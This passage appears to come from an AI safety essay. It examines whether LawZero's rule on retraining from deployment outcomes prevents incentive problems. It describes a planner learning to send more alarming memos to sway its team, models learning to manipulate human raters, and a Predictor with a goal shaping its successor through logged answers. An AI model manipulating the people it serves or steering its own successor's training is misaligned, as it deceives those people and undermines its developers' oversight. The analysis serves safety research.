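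This result is far better than that of the passive Atari agents. One likely reason is that the specialists started as copies of the same model as the student, so their early attempts resembled what the student would have written. The tasks also end after one answer, so a mistake can't affect later situations. A smaller student, not a copy of that model, still scored 38.1% on MATH, compared with 36.5% for the method with practice, but it did worse on easier word problems.

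The specialists did learn from their own results, which matters for incentives. The new model did not, but its file records what the specialists discovered while being rewarded for it. Because automatic checks can grade mathematics and code, the specialists had little opportunity to learn manipulation here. If the reward had been people's ratings, the file might have contained hundreds of thousands of attempts by models learning to sway raters, with the successful ones marked as good examples.

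### Is LawZero's rule for later datasets enough?

Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing models by live results, but they let the consequences of a released model enter a later run's dataset as ordinary records. This rule is sensible for a Predictor. If the new records show how the team responded to alarming memos, the next Predictor will estimate the effect of such memos more accurately, and its estimate will fall if the team has stopped responding to them. Nothing in the training makes it favour alarming memos for having worked.

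For a planner that imitates successes, the same rule provides almost no protection. RECAP also adds the robot's attempts to a larger dataset for the next run, and when the memo planner did the same, its share of alarming memos still rose from 50% to about 70%. The rule protects a Predictor better because a Predictor is trained to explain outcomes, whereas this kind of planner is trained to repeat the actions that succeeded. Building a planner on top of a Predictor only moves the problem to the search for the most successful plan, which will exploit each improvement in the Predictor's knowledge of how people react.

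Even for a Predictor, the formal guarantee covers one run at a time. Consequence invariance compares possible futures while holding the past fixed. By the second run, the effects of the first Predictor's answers are part of that past, so the symmetry no longer applies to them. Bengio and colleagues also say in their introduction that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future Predictors. Retraining on those outcomes is consistent with this only if "selection" means favouring a model because of its results, rather than any influence of those results on what the next model learns.

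Developers' logs have to show which answers came from the system, or the next model may treat an old forecast as independent evidence. The logs also have to include failures. If developers add only the weeks that went well, perhaps just to keep the data clean, even plain imitation training teaches the model to imitate only successes.

Retraining would also give a Predictor that had somehow developed a goal a way to pursue it. The Predictor could write answers that would influence its successor once they entered the records. Training never rewards this, but that doesn't protect against a Predictor that already has such a goal, so Bengio and colleagues have to rely on their argument that dangerous Predictors are rare.

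Developers could adopt a stricter rule and leave every record of the system's own plans out of later datasets. They would then lose the kind of data that doubled the robots' throughput, and the system's plans would still have some influence on the remaining data. At the parcel depot, for example, dispatchers who had worked alongside the planner for a year might copy its false deadlines into their own plans, which the next dataset would include as human plans.
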